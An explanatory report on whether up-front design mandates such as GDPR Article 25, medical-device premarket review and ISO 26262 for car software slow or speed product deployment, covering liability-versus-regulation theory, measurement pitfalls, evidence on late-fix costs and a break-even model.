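# Up-front design mandates and deployment speed in regulated software: evidence from data protection, medical devices and cars

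## What an up-front design mandate is and how its effects are measured

An up-front design mandate is a duty, set by law or by contract, to build a safety or privacy property into a product, or to demonstrate that the product has it, before release. European data protection law, for example, requires companies to plan for privacy while designing a system. A company that writes the software for an insulin pump usually needs permission from a regulator or a government-appointed body before it can sell the pump. Carmakers and their suppliers develop the code for brakes and steering under a standard that sets out how to analyse hazards, run tests and keep records.

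Critics say these duties slow development with paperwork and waiting and lead companies to abandon products, while defenders say early work prevents expensive repairs later. The dispute has spread to artificial intelligence since lawmakers began writing similar duties for it, including in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Data protection, medical devices and cars already have years of relevant records, but these are easy to misread, partly because "mandate", "speed" and "incident" each cover several different things.

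### Mandates, liability and voluntary practice

The main alternative to acting before release, which economists call *ex ante*, is acting after harm, or *ex post*. Ex post tools include court-ordered damages, fines and recalls. Here, a recall means any correction or removal of a product already sold, including a repair by software update.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), is the standard comparison of the two approaches. It identifies four factors that decide which works better: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. In software, the first factor usually favours liability, because a firm tends to know its own code better than regulators do. The second and third can favour regulation. A start-up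 with little money loses no more from a catastrophe than from a moderate accident, and a person whose location data leaked to a broker may never find out, and so never sue. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes from a formal model that neither approach is always better and that society generally does best with both.

Shavell later compared the costs of enforcing regulation and negligence rules in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012). In his example, a sprinkler system costs a restaurant $2,000 and cuts the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers save $3,000 in expected harm and are worth buying. Checking whether a restaurant has them costs $500. Under regulation, an inspector checks every restaurant, at $500 each. Under negligence, a court checks only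 the 1% that have a fire despite the sprinklers, at an average of $5 per restaurant. Owners still install sprinklers because without them each would face expected liability of $4,000 (4% of $100,000).

The example assumes that owners can pay and that courts make no mistakes, and Shavell grants that regulation may be the better tool where firms lack the money or victims cannot prove what caused the harm. Those assumptions are much less realistic for a privacy leak or a rare fault in brake software than for a restaurant fire. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, instead assumed that courts make mistakes, which makes lawsuits unpredictable and keeps firms away from useful activity. A safety standard set in advance can then bring firms into a market, provided that meeting the standard reduces or removes the penalties. So theory alone does not settle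 whether a mandate raises or lowers the number of products.

A mandate also differs from good practice that a firm adopts by choice. The effect of a mandate is the difference between what firms do under it and what they would have done anyway. Food companies, for example, have their own reasons to keep their products safe. If every company already ran the tests that a new rule required, the rule would change neither speed nor safety, however strict it was.

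### What a rule can fix

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work they regulate. A technology-based rule fixes the design, for example by requiring every pump to have a particular alarm. A performance-based rule fixes the result, for example by requiring a car to stop within a set distance, and lets the maker choose the brakes. A management-based rule requires the firm to find its own hazards, write a plan for dealing with them and keep records, without fixing the design or the result. Engineers usually call this a process standard.

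Their clearest example comes from American meat and poultry plants. Under rules the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, each plant lists the hazards at every stage of production, picks the points where it can control them, sets its own limit for each point, monitors the limits, and writes down what it will do when something exceeds one. The plant needs no approval for this plan before it starts work, though inspectors may review the plan and the records later. A process rule can also require much less. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less of them, but does not require them to carry out the plan.

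According to Coglianese and Lazer, design rules work where firms operate alike and technology is stable, and result rules work where the authority can measure results at low cost. Where firms differ and results are hard to observe, a process rule may be the only practical choice. Software fits this last case well, since products differ, change often and fail rarely or invisibly. The conditions that lead a regulator to choose a process rule also make it hard to establish afterwards whether the rule worked. Expectations of process rules should also be modest. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought that such strategies can bring improvements, but ones too small or too unreliable to protect the environment on their own.

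Premarket review, by contrast, concerns who checks a product and when. A regulator or an appointed body must clear the product before the maker may sell it. The reviewers may look at a design feature, a test result or the maker's process documents, and often at all three. The alternative is self-certification, in which the maker declares that the product complies and sells it, and the authority checks afterwards. This difference may affect deployment speed more than the content of the rule does, because a company that certifies its own product can set its launch date without waiting for a reviewer.

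### Three regimes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. Its Article 25, *Data protection by design and by default*, binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must take suitable technical and organisational measures both when it chooses the means of processing and during the processing. Usually nobody reviews the system before launch, and national data protection authorities check later, sometimes after a complaint. Fines for breaching Article 25 can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, which is half the GDPR's maximum. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) cites a public list of 1,279 GDPR fines up to September 2022, most of them for €10,000 or less.

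For medical devices, the duty falls on the manufacturer, and most devices that pose more than a low risk are checked before sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this. A moderate-risk device usually needs 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. A high-risk device needs premarket approval (PMA), which is stricter and usually requires clinical evidence. Many low-risk devices need neither. In the EU, governments designate certification organisations, known as notified bodies, to assess everything above the lowest risk class. A maker that fails cannot legally sell the device, so it faces more testing and a longer wait, and sometimes has to drop the product.

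Cars are subject to several kinds of rules. The international standard ISO 26262 sets out a process for developing electrical and electronic systems so that malfunctions don't create unreasonable risk (functional safety). The standard is formally voluntary, but it becomes a mandate when a carmaker writes it into a supplier's contract and sends assessors to check. A supplier that falls short can lose the business. Separate laws govern the finished vehicle. In the EU, an authority must approve each vehicle type before sale (type approval). In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects afterwards and can force a recall.

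### What "speed" can mean

Suppose a company is building an infusion pump, a software-controlled device that feeds drugs into a vein. The pump's time to market is the time from the start of development to the first lawful sale, including any wait for review. Several other measures of time cover part of that period or overlap with it.

Development time runs until the company thinks the pump is ready. A mandate adds hazard analysis, tests and documents to this stage, but may remove some rework, meaning redesign needed because someone found a fault or a breach of a rule late. Review time runs from the company's application to the regulator's decision. The regulator may send the file back with questions, so review time can be measured either as total calendar time or without the weeks the company spends answering.

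Official statistics seldom capture another delay, the wait for the rules to become clear. A company that does not know what evidence the regulator will accept may hold the project back or build to its best guess of the requirements. After launch, the rules can also affect how long it takes to ship an update. Software makers release one product many times, so a rule that adds three weeks to every security fix may cost more, and expose users to more risk, than one that adds three months to the first release. These delays can overlap. A team can write documents while it waits for an answer, for example, so adding the durations together overstates the total delay.

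Products that never launch have no time to market, so leaving them out of an average can hide a slowdown. For example, four projects might take 6, 8, 10 and 20 months without a mandate, an average of 11. If a new mandate adds two months to each and the company drops the longest because it is no longer profitable, the remaining three take 8, 10 and 12 months, an average of 10. The average falls even though the mandate slowed every project. Studies that look only at launched products can therefore mistake a slowdown for a speedup, with no sign of the error in their data.

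### Quality and incident rates

Quality is a property of the product. It covers how many defects the product has, how well it resists attack, how much personal data it collects and how useful it is. Usefulness is included because a maker can make almost anything safer by removing features. An incident is an event in use, such as a crash, an overdose or a data breach. A good product with millions of users can have more incidents than a bad one with few users.

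An incident count therefore has to be divided by a measure of how much the product was used. Suppose a pump model had 40 overdoses in 2020, when hospitals used 10,000 of the pumps, and 60 in 2024, when they used 30,000. The count rose by half, but the rate fell from four overdoses per thousand pumps to two.

Regulators often know how many problems have been reported but not how much the products are used. The FDA's public files of problem reports contain 304,407 device records for 2010 and 2,888,001 for 2025, more than nine times as many, according to its *MDR Data Files*. More devices, more diligent reporting or worse products could each account for part of the rise. One event can also produce several records, since the hospital, the distributor and the manufacturer may each file a report. The agency warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that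 these reports alone cannot establish the incidence of any event, partly because it does not know how often people use each device.

Car safety data have the same gap. Since 2021 NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named companies to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or automated driving was in use, but not how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. A maker whose cars transmit crash data automatically may also report more crashes than a rival that hears about them only from customers. IIHS, a safety research institute funded by American insurers, has urged the agency to require standardised reporting of miles travelled. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, was able to obtain mileage records from several manufacturers. It pooled them to assess driver-assistance systems, and its results agreed with earlier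 studies.

Whether a mandate appears to reduce incidents can depend on the denominator, so a claim that it did means little without one. If a privacy law leads a company to delete half of its customer records but break-ins continue at the same rate, each break-in exposes fewer people, so harm per customer falls. Breaches per company stay the same, and breaches per million records double.

### Difference-in-differences

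Even a good rate cannot show by itself what a mandate did, because other things change in the same years. Most economic studies of the GDPR, and many studies of other rules, address this with a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change in a regulated group with the change over the same period in a similar unregulated group. The invented numbers below give the average time to market for two groups of software makers.

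| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated makers | 12 months | 15 months | +3 |
| Unregulated makers | 10 months | 11 months | +1 |
| Gap between the groups | 2 months | 4 months | +2 |

Comparing the regulated makers before and after the rule gives an estimated delay of three months, and comparing the two groups after the rule gives four. If the regulated makers would have slowed by one month anyway, as the unregulated makers did, both estimates are too high and the rule caused a delay of two months.

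*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022), a survey of the method, sets out the two conditions on which the comparison depends. The first is that, without the rule, the two groups' outcomes would have moved in parallel on average. The second is that nobody in the regulated group changed behaviour before the rule took effect. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years, but they cannot observe what would have happened to the regulated group without the rule.

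Large digital laws tend to affect firms in the comparison group too, which biases the estimate. The GDPR covers companies outside Europe that serve Europeans, and some global firms gave all their customers the European treatment because one system is cheaper to run than two. Suppose the unregulated makers in the table slowed down only because they copied the new process. Without the rule, the regulated makers would then have stayed at 12 months, so the rule added three months, but the method gives an estimate of two. The method can also overstate an effect. Johnson describes a study by Jia and colleagues, who compared venture investment in European technology firms with investment in American ones. Any funds that the GDPR drove from Europe to the United States would lower the European figure and raise the American one, so the comparison would overstate the loss in Europe.

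Researchers have found partial ways round this. Some compare firms that depend heavily on data with firms that depend on it less, inside the regulated area. Johnson and two co-authors compared websites with their own records from a year earlier, which rules out spillover between groups but assumes that the two years would otherwise have been alike. In *GDPR* (2025), a concept paper for an academic meeting, the French data protection authority CNIL argued that most studies of the law's effects look at digital business and online advertising, where the burden is heaviest, so their results overstate the costs for the rest of the economy. CNIL enforces the law and has an interest in the answer, but its point about coverage is still valid.

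Early adaptation distorts the "before" figure. The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018, which gave firms two years to react. If early compliance had already added a month to the 12 shown in the table for regulated makers, then the rule added three months in total, but the method again finds two. Companies can also rush products out before a deadline. That shortens the "before" times and reduces the number of launches afterwards, so the rule looks worse than it is. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) separates two events that many studies blur, the decision to adopt a policy and the point when it takes effect. A study has to state which of them it measures, because firms may respond to the announcement alone.

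Measured effects also depend on how many firms comply. In a survey that Johnson cites, a majority of firms said that they did not yet comply with the GDPR when enforcement began. If only half of the regulated makers in the table changed anything, an average delay of two months means four months for those firms and none for the others. A finding of "no effect" is even more ambiguous, because it could mean that the rule was harmless or that firms ignored it. Heavy compliance costs and weak enforcement can exist in the same country at the same time, although CNIL argues otherwise, because careful firms can spend heavily while others bet that they won't be inspected. Johnson's review reports this kind of variation by industry, country and firm size.

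Incident figures can mislead when a law requires firms to report incidents as well as to be safe. The GDPR, for example, requires firms to notify the authority of a personal data breach, normally within 72 hours. Suppose a country has 50 breaches a year, of which firms disclose 20. A new law cuts breaches to 35, but firms must now report them and disclose 28. Official figures would show a 40% rise, although breaches fell by 30%. Comparison with an unregulated group does not solve this, because only the regulated group's reporting changes. It helps to use an outcome that someone other than the firms records. Romanosky and colleagues studied American laws that force firms to disclose breaches. They measured identity theft instead of breach notices and found that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by 6.1%.

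Changes in reporting rules can distort trends in either direction. In June 2019 the FDA ended a programme under which it had received some device reports outside its main public database, and the number of device records in that database rose from 1.05 million in 2018 to 1.33 million in 2019. The count had already been rising for years, so the total doesn't show how much of the increase came from the change. In June 2025 NHTSA added a damage threshold for reporting less severe crashes of automated vehicles, which lowers the count without making any car safer. A rule can also interfere with the tools used to measure its effects. After the GDPR took effect, the analytics company Adobe recorded about 12% less activity on the websites that Goldberg and colleagues studied, partly because some people who still visited the sites had refused consent to tracking and no longer appeared in the data.

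### Three hard cases

If a developer deleted a mobile app on 24 May 2018, the day before the GDPR applied, the deletion would not affect time to market, because the app had already launched. It would count as a loss of supply, like a product that never launched. Article 25 covers existing apps because the duty continues during processing, so the developer had to either rework the old design or give it up. How much the deletion matters depends on whether anyone used the app, but a count of apps gives an abandoned flashlight app the same weight as a popular calendar app. If the deleted apps collected more data than the survivors, average privacy in the store improves although no app improved. The cause of deletions is also uncertain, because app stores remove apps for their own reasons, and researchers dispute how many of the exits in 2018 came from the law and how many from Google's Play Store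 policies.

The effects of a mandate are also hard to measure when a device goes on sale abroad first. If a company starts work on a heart monitor in 2020 and sells it in Europe in 2023 and in the United States in 2025, its time to market is three years if any country counts and five for American patients. The two-year gap may not all be due to stricter American review, because the company may have applied late, run an extra trial, or chosen to earn money in Europe before paying for an American launch. Only the period between application and decision is review time. Safety is also hard to compare. By 2025 American regulators and doctors could learn from two years of European use, so a better American safety record might be due partly to the review and partly to that earlier experience.

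Suppose a carmaker finds that its driver-assistance software misreads some lane markings, and sends corrected code to a million cars overnight. In the United States, if the fault is a safety defect, this is a recall, even though no car goes to a garage. It is also rework, and evidence that a defect got past whatever process the maker followed. Yet the carmaker scores very well on the time taken to ship an update. Cheap repairs may also make companies readier to announce recalls, so that recall counts go up while drivers get safer. The number of recalls is therefore a poor measure of safety here. Better measures would be crashes per mile before and after the update, and the number of days that drivers spent on the road with the faulty version.

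## Why early requirements might save time and why they might cost it

The carmaker in the last example could repair a million cars overnight because the fault was in the software. If its engineers had chosen a camera that could not detect worn lane markings, an update would not have fixed the problem, and the company would have had to replace parts or wait for the next model. The claim that up-front mandates save time rests on mistakes like this, which are easy to avoid during design and hard to undo in a finished product.

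The argument that a mandate can bring launches forward, even though it adds work, depends on four premises. Fixing a fault costs more the later a team finds it. Firms left alone start safety and privacy work too late. Firms that don't know what regulators or courts will expect stop hesitating once there is a clear rule. And customers buy a product sooner if they trust it. Researchers have mostly measured the cost of late fixes, and have found smaller increases than the usual slogans suggest.

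### What late fixes cost

McConnell's *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001) gives the basic reason to expect early requirements to speed up deployment. Changing one sentence of a requirements document late in a project may mean rewriting hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual. The highest published estimate he had seen was that a requirements error could cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct in the field as it would soon after it was made.

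Most such figures go back to the American software engineer Barry Boehm. His 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics* plots the cost of a fix against the project phase in which it is made, using 1970s data from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The cost rose about a hundredfold on large projects and much less on small ones. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) restated the finding but added the word "often". They put the ratio nearer 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems, and noted that good architecture reduces it even for large critical ones by confining most fixes to small modules.

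The evidence behind the larger number is thin. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the citations and found that nearly all led to Boehm's book or related work. They identified nine sources with data from real projects but generally could no longer obtain the underlying figures. For two of Boehm's four original sources, it is unclear whether "cost" meant working time or money. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sets of ratios as study results, but only Boehm's came from real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

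Another popular version gives a cost of 1 unit in design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release, and credits the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". According to *Rubric*, an online research note, the citation leads to course notes from 1981, and the institute was an internal IBM training programme. The software newsletter Computer Things concludes that the study doesn't exist. *Diseased disciplines*, an online essay, traces another chart to an author who had admitted in an earlier article that the study behind it did not record repair times accurately and used averages from other studies instead.

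Recent papers still repeat the old multipliers. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) repeats the claim that security flaws cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix when they are found after deployment. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) also cites several of the multipliers, but at least calls their application to its own field, data labelling, a hypothesis.

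Menzies and colleagues also ran their own test on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. Developers on these projects logged their hours and recorded when each defect arose and when someone removed it. The researchers divided the time spent in each review or testing session by the number of defects removed, then checked whether defects took longer to remove when they had survived more phases.

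Errors found later mostly did not take significantly longer to deal with. The median coding error took 10 minutes in code review and 16 minutes in acceptance testing, the last check with users. The only statistically clear rise was for planning errors that lasted until developers tested individual units of code, which took 24 minutes instead of 8. Requirements errors rose from 13 minutes in the first review to 33 when the team combined its code with other people's, but the times varied so much that the rise could be due to chance. The data therefore rule out a hundredfold rise in the typical time to fix an error before delivery, but not a doubling or a few errors that took far longer.

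These projects were also a favourable sample. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method that requires developers to inspect their own and each other's work before testing, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it. The typical project had six people and lasted two months. Teams found 44% of defects before they wrote any code. A method designed to catch faults early may well keep late faults easy to fix, in which case the result is consistent with the argument for early work. The data also stop at delivery, so they exclude field failures like Boehm's.

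In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) matched 7,128 bugs found after release with as many caught before release in the same open-source projects. The median bug caught before release took 14 days to close. The median bug found after release took about twice as long, at 25 days in C or C++ projects and 28 days in Java projects. These are calendar days, though, and a bug report can sit untouched for weeks. Fixes after release involved about the same number of people and only slightly larger code changes.

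Averages may hide the faults that matter most for mandates. In an industrial case described in *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), few defects came from the design stage, but several of those surfaced much later and needed disproportionately large fixes. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) suggests, as a judgement rather than a measurement, that costs rise most when an error is built into the architecture, contracts or stored data. Many safety and privacy requirements affect these parts of a system. If an app copies each customer's address into thirty databases, a later duty to delete it on request means changing all thirty.

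*Automating the RMF* (2025) gives a first-hand example from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services. The team did not want to maintain its own operating systems, so at the design stage it reworked a security scanner, which normally needs a server, to run without one. The team reports that this removed a lot of compliance work later, but it did not measure how much, and nobody built a server-based version for comparison.

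The timing of the savings is a more awkward problem for the speed argument. Only faults found before launch can delay it, but the better evidence of higher repair costs comes from faults found after launch. Boehm and Basili estimated that highly dependable software costs about 50% more per instruction to develop than low-dependability software. It then costs about 15% less to maintain than to develop, while low-dependability software costs about 50% more to maintain than to develop. If development is 30% of the life-cycle total and maintenance 70%, the two cost nearly the same overall, at 1.34 and 1.35 times the cost of developing an instruction of low-dependability software. But the firm making the more dependable product does more of the work before it can sell anything.

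### Late starts, hesitation and trust

A mandate can speed firms up only if they don't already do safety work at the best moment for their own schedules, and there are signs that they don't. Boehm and Basili put avoidable rework at 40 to 50% of the effort on software projects, and named hastily written requirements as a major source. *Costs of Secure Software Development* (Boehm and Venson, 2020) cites an analysis of publicly reported vulnerabilities in which 93% of buffer errors, where a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory, resulted from a single condition. Typically the programmer had failed to check a limit. A routine early check seems likely to catch mistakes this simple.

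But a firm pays for its own rework, so it has a reason to avoid it even without a law. Shavell's point that firms don't pay for all the harm they cause explains why they might do too little safety work, but not why they would misjudge their own launch dates. They might do that if managers reward visible features over invisible checks, or if teams don't know what they will need later. Both are common complaints, but a mandate saves time only to the extent that they are true of the firm in question.

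The idea that a clear rule ends hesitation is mostly argument so far, although Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model gives it a theoretical basis and German innovation surveys, covered in the next section, offer some evidence on the GDPR. Whether a rule has this effect depends largely on its wording. If a rule says that every infusion pump must sound an alarm when its tube is blocked, the designer knows what is required. Article 25 of the GDPR calls only for suitable measures, so a designer who was unsure before remains unsure and now also risks a fine.

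Trust could help most where customers cannot judge a product themselves. A hospital cannot inspect a medical pump's code, so a regulator's clearance might spare it months of its own tests. That would bring forward the manufacturer's revenue, but not the launch. When the law requires the same clearance of every pump maker, none gains an advantage over the others, and the only benefit is sales to customers who would otherwise have bought no pump.

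### Where delay comes from

Much compliance work takes about the same effort whatever the size of the firm. Suppose a hazard analysis and its paperwork take one person six months. A start-up with four engineers loses the equivalent of six weeks of everybody's work, while a company with hundreds of engineers can give the job to one specialist. Small firms may respond by leaving the market or never entering it. The OECD raises this possibility for environmental rules, and adds that higher barriers to entry could weaken competition and lower productivity. It is unclear how much extra work such rules create in software. Published estimates of the effort that security requirements add vary widely and rest mostly on unvalidated expert judgement, according to *The Impact of Software Security Practices on Development Effort* (Venson, 2019).

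Some delays recur with every release. Many companies run automatic security checks each time a programmer submits code, and block the change if a check fails. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) lists drawbacks that researchers have collected, including slower releases, tools that don't work together, and false alarms that developers have to sort through. Early checks can therefore find faults sooner but still slow a team down if most of what they flag is harmless.

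Queues are a separate cause of delay because they depend on other firms' applications. If a regulator can decide ten applications a month and receives eleven, the backlog grows by one each month. After a year, a new applicant has twelve others ahead of it and waits more than a month for its review to start. Good preparation can reduce the regulator's questions after that point, but it can't shorten the wait in the queue.

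A firm that doesn't know what satisfies a rule may wait, guess or gather far more evidence than the regulator wants. The rule then causes the hesitation that, according to the speed argument, it should end. The effect should be strongest for the first product of its type, when neither the firm nor the reviewer has an example to follow. Approval has taken longer for pioneering medical devices than for later ones, as the section on device review describes.

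The most basic objection to early requirements is that lawmakers may set them before anyone understands the technology. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. While a technology is young, society could still change its course easily but doesn't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Lawmakers who act early may therefore require safeguards against the wrong danger, but if they wait, they have to overcome the investments, habits and companies that depend on the status quo.

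Collingridge proposed ways for governments to deal with the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people cite the dilemma far more often than his remedies. He wanted choices that are easy to reverse, which meant keeping several options open, preferring technologies that tolerate mistakes, and avoiding projects with long lead times and large sunk costs. For software, this is an argument against rules that prescribe a detailed design and for requirements that make later correction easier, such as records of what a system did or a way to return to the previous version.

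The dilemma is also weaker in some fields than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, separates the novelty of a technology from the novelty of its hazards. A new engine may be poorly understood, but governments can regulate its exhaust early because engineers know what exhaust does to lungs. Nuclear power and civil aviation pose less predictable dangers, but their few expert operators can add several layers of protection. The hard cases are harms that nobody has seen before or that depend on how millions of people will use a product. By this reasoning, an infusion pump with novel software is a fairly good candidate for early rules, since doctors have long known what an overdose does. The social effects of collecting everyone's location are harder to specify in advance.

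### The Porter hypothesis

Environmental economists have debated a broader form of this question since 1991, when the Harvard economist Michael Porter claimed that well-designed regulation could make firms more competitive. According to *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011), virtually all economists at the time thought that requiring a firm to cut pollution restricted its options and so reduced its profits, because the firm would already have made any profitable cuts. Porter argued that firms overlook profitable ways to cut pollution, and that strict but flexible rules make firms look for them.

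The weak version of Porter's claim is that regulation leads firms to innovate, and the strong version is that this innovation raises productivity enough to outweigh the cost of complying. The strong version corresponds to the claim that a mandate speeds up development. Ambec and Cohen (2013) reviewed the theory and the data more than twenty years after Porter first made the claim and still found conflicting evidence.

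The largest count of estimates is in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018), which covers more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications of how environmental rules affect productivity or competitiveness. The estimates varied widely in direction and significance, and the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of firms or industries.

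One possible reason for that gap is that a rule can drive out the least productive firms. If their customers move to more productive ones, the country's average productivity can rise even though no single firm improved. The dropped project in the previous section distorted the average time to market in the same way. The environmental studies also measured productivity and competitiveness, not launch dates, so they are only loosely relevant to software. They still give reason to doubt confident claims that regulation must slow firms down or that it pays for itself.

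### A break-even rule

An early requirement shortens the expected time to market only if it prevents more delay, on average, than it adds. Suppose a product takes 12 months to develop, with a 30% chance that the team discovers a serious failure late and needs another 8 months to repair it. The expected time to market is 12 + 0.3 × 8 = 14.4 months. If a mandate adds 1.5 months of analysis and testing but cuts the chance of a late failure to 10%, the expected time is 12 + 1.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 14.3 months, or about three days less.

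In general, let *a* be the added work in months, *w* the wait for any review, *R* the length of the rework, and *p₀* and *p₁* the chances of a late failure without and with the mandate. Development time appears on both sides and cancels out. The mandate saves time only if

*a* + *w* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *R*.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 months, slightly more than the 1.5 months of added work. The table shows how much changing one assumption affects the result.

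| Case | Without mandate | With mandate | Effect of mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rework takes 8 months | 14.4 months | 14.3 months | 0.1 months faster |
| Rework takes 4 months | 13.2 months | 13.9 months | 0.7 months slower |
| Rework takes 16 months | 16.8 months | 15.1 months | 1.7 months faster |
| Rework takes 8 months, plus a 7-month review | 14.4 months | 21.3 months | 6.9 months slower |

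Whether a mandate saves time overall depends on how much work late fixes take, which is disputed. If they take as little work as in the projects that Menzies and colleagues studied, few mandates will save more time than they add. Mandates on architecture or stored data are more likely to, because rework there can take many months.

With a long review, the mandate slows deployment almost regardless of the other numbers. If it adds 7 months of waiting and 1.5 months of work, it has to save 8.5 months of expected rework to break even. Even if it prevented every late failure, it would save time only if each failure would have caused more than 28 months of rework. Because the review can overlap with other stages, *w* should include only the weeks by which it postpones the launch. However, a rejected application may have to rejoin the queue, which would lengthen the wait.

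A mandate can also shorten rework by exposing failures earlier, even if it prevents none. If the chance of failure stays at 30% but the repair takes 3 months instead of 8, the expected saving is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 months, which equals the time the added work takes.

A mandate can reduce the average time to launch and still slow most projects. Without the mandate in the first case, 70% of projects launch after 12 months and the other 30% after 20. With it, 90% launch after 13.5 months and 10% after 21.5. The typical project is therefore six weeks slower, although the mean is slightly lower. Managers who report that a rule delayed them may be right about their own project even when the rule saves time overall, and a study that compares medians will find a delay while one that compares means will find almost no difference.

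### Harm that the firm does not count

A mandate that slows a firm down may still be worth having, because the calculation so far includes only the firm's time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across society.

In the case with the 7-month review, suppose that each month of delay costs the firm €100,000 in profit, or €690,000 in total. Suppose also that the mandate cuts the chance of an accident that does €20 million of harm to users from 10% to 2%, avoiding €1.6 million in expected harm. If victims could recover only a tenth of their losses in court, the firm would count only €160,000 of this and see the mandate as a loss of €530,000. When all the harm to users is counted, the mandate has a net benefit of €910,000, before the cost of running the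 review.

But delay can also hurt users, and the firm's profit doesn't reflect all of their losses. If the product is a better pump and patients lose €200,000 of benefit for each month they wait, the 6.9-month wait costs them €1.38 million, making the mandate €470,000 worse than having no mandate. On these numbers, the mandate would be worthwhile only if the review took less than about five and a half months.

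## Data protection by design and the speed of product development

In the break-even calculation, waiting for a review delayed the launch far more than the extra work did. The GDPR mostly avoids that delay, because a company can usually launch a new app or database without anyone's permission. If the law slows development, it does so mainly by adding work, leaving teams unsure how much they must do to comply, or making some projects not worth finishing.

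### What Articles 25 and 35 require

Article 25 sets out two duties. Data protection by design requires the controller to build the law's principles, such as collecting no more personal data than it needs, into its systems and procedures. The measures can be technical, like replacing names with codes, or organisational, like training staff. Data protection by default requires a system's standard settings to limit it to the data needed for each purpose. This limit covers how much data the system collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. A social network, for example, may not make a new user's details public until the user acts to allow it.

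The design duty starts when the controller decides how it will process the data, so it applies to a team that is still sketching a customer database. When choosing safeguards, the controller may take into account the available technology, the cost, the kind of processing and the risk to people. The law doesn't list the safeguards each controller needs, and a hospital and a florist may need very different ones even if both store names and addresses.

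Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller to write a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the processing, the risks and the safeguards. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing starts. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can add another six. This is the closest the GDPR comes to premarket review, and it could postpone a launch by 14 weeks, or longer if the authority asks for more information.

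### Why the duty falls on the user of a tool

A clinic that buys appointment software is a controller under the GDPR because it decides why and how to process its patients' data. The software's maker is not a controller if it never handles the data, and the GDPR's preamble only encourages product makers to keep data protection in mind. The burden therefore falls on the users of a technology rather than its designers, according to *Still losing the race with technology* (2024), a legal article on the scope of Article 25.

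Lawmakers wanted to hold whoever controls the data responsible. In 2012 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises on EU law, expected that these controllers would then demand compliant products, giving toolmakers a reason to build them. This works only if customers have enough bargaining power. Under this approach, a toolmaker may also first hear of a requirement when a prospective customer asks about it. The design is finished by then, so complying can require a late change to the product's requirements.

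A software firm that stores the clinic's data on its own servers is a "processor", which handles data on a controller's behalf. The clinic may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it remains responsible for complying with Article 25. Michelakaki and Barros Vale (2023), in *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default*, describe a Polish case in which intruders copied the records of 137,314 of an energy company's customers from a supplier's system. The Polish authority found that the energy company had breached Article 25 by failing to audit the supplier.

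### How authorities have enforced Article 25

Michelakaki and Barros Vale found more than 150 decisions by data protection authorities that mentioned Article 25 up to March 2023, or around thirty a year across Europe. Most of the fines they describe are small. The Italian authority fined the city of Rome €800,000, partly because it had not told the company running its parking meters how long to keep drivers' number plates. The Finnish authority fined an employer €16,000 for tracking its employees' vehicles by GPS without an impact assessment, and also found a breach of Article 25.

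In the much larger Instagram case, the Irish authority fined the service's owner €405 million, including €75 million for breaches of Article 25. It objected that children could open business accounts that published their contact details, and that these accounts were public by default.

Authorities have given little weight to arguments about cost, even though Article 25 of the GDPR mentions it. Bologna airport argued that encrypting whistleblowers' reports would be too expensive, but the Italian authority rejected this and fined the airport €40,000.

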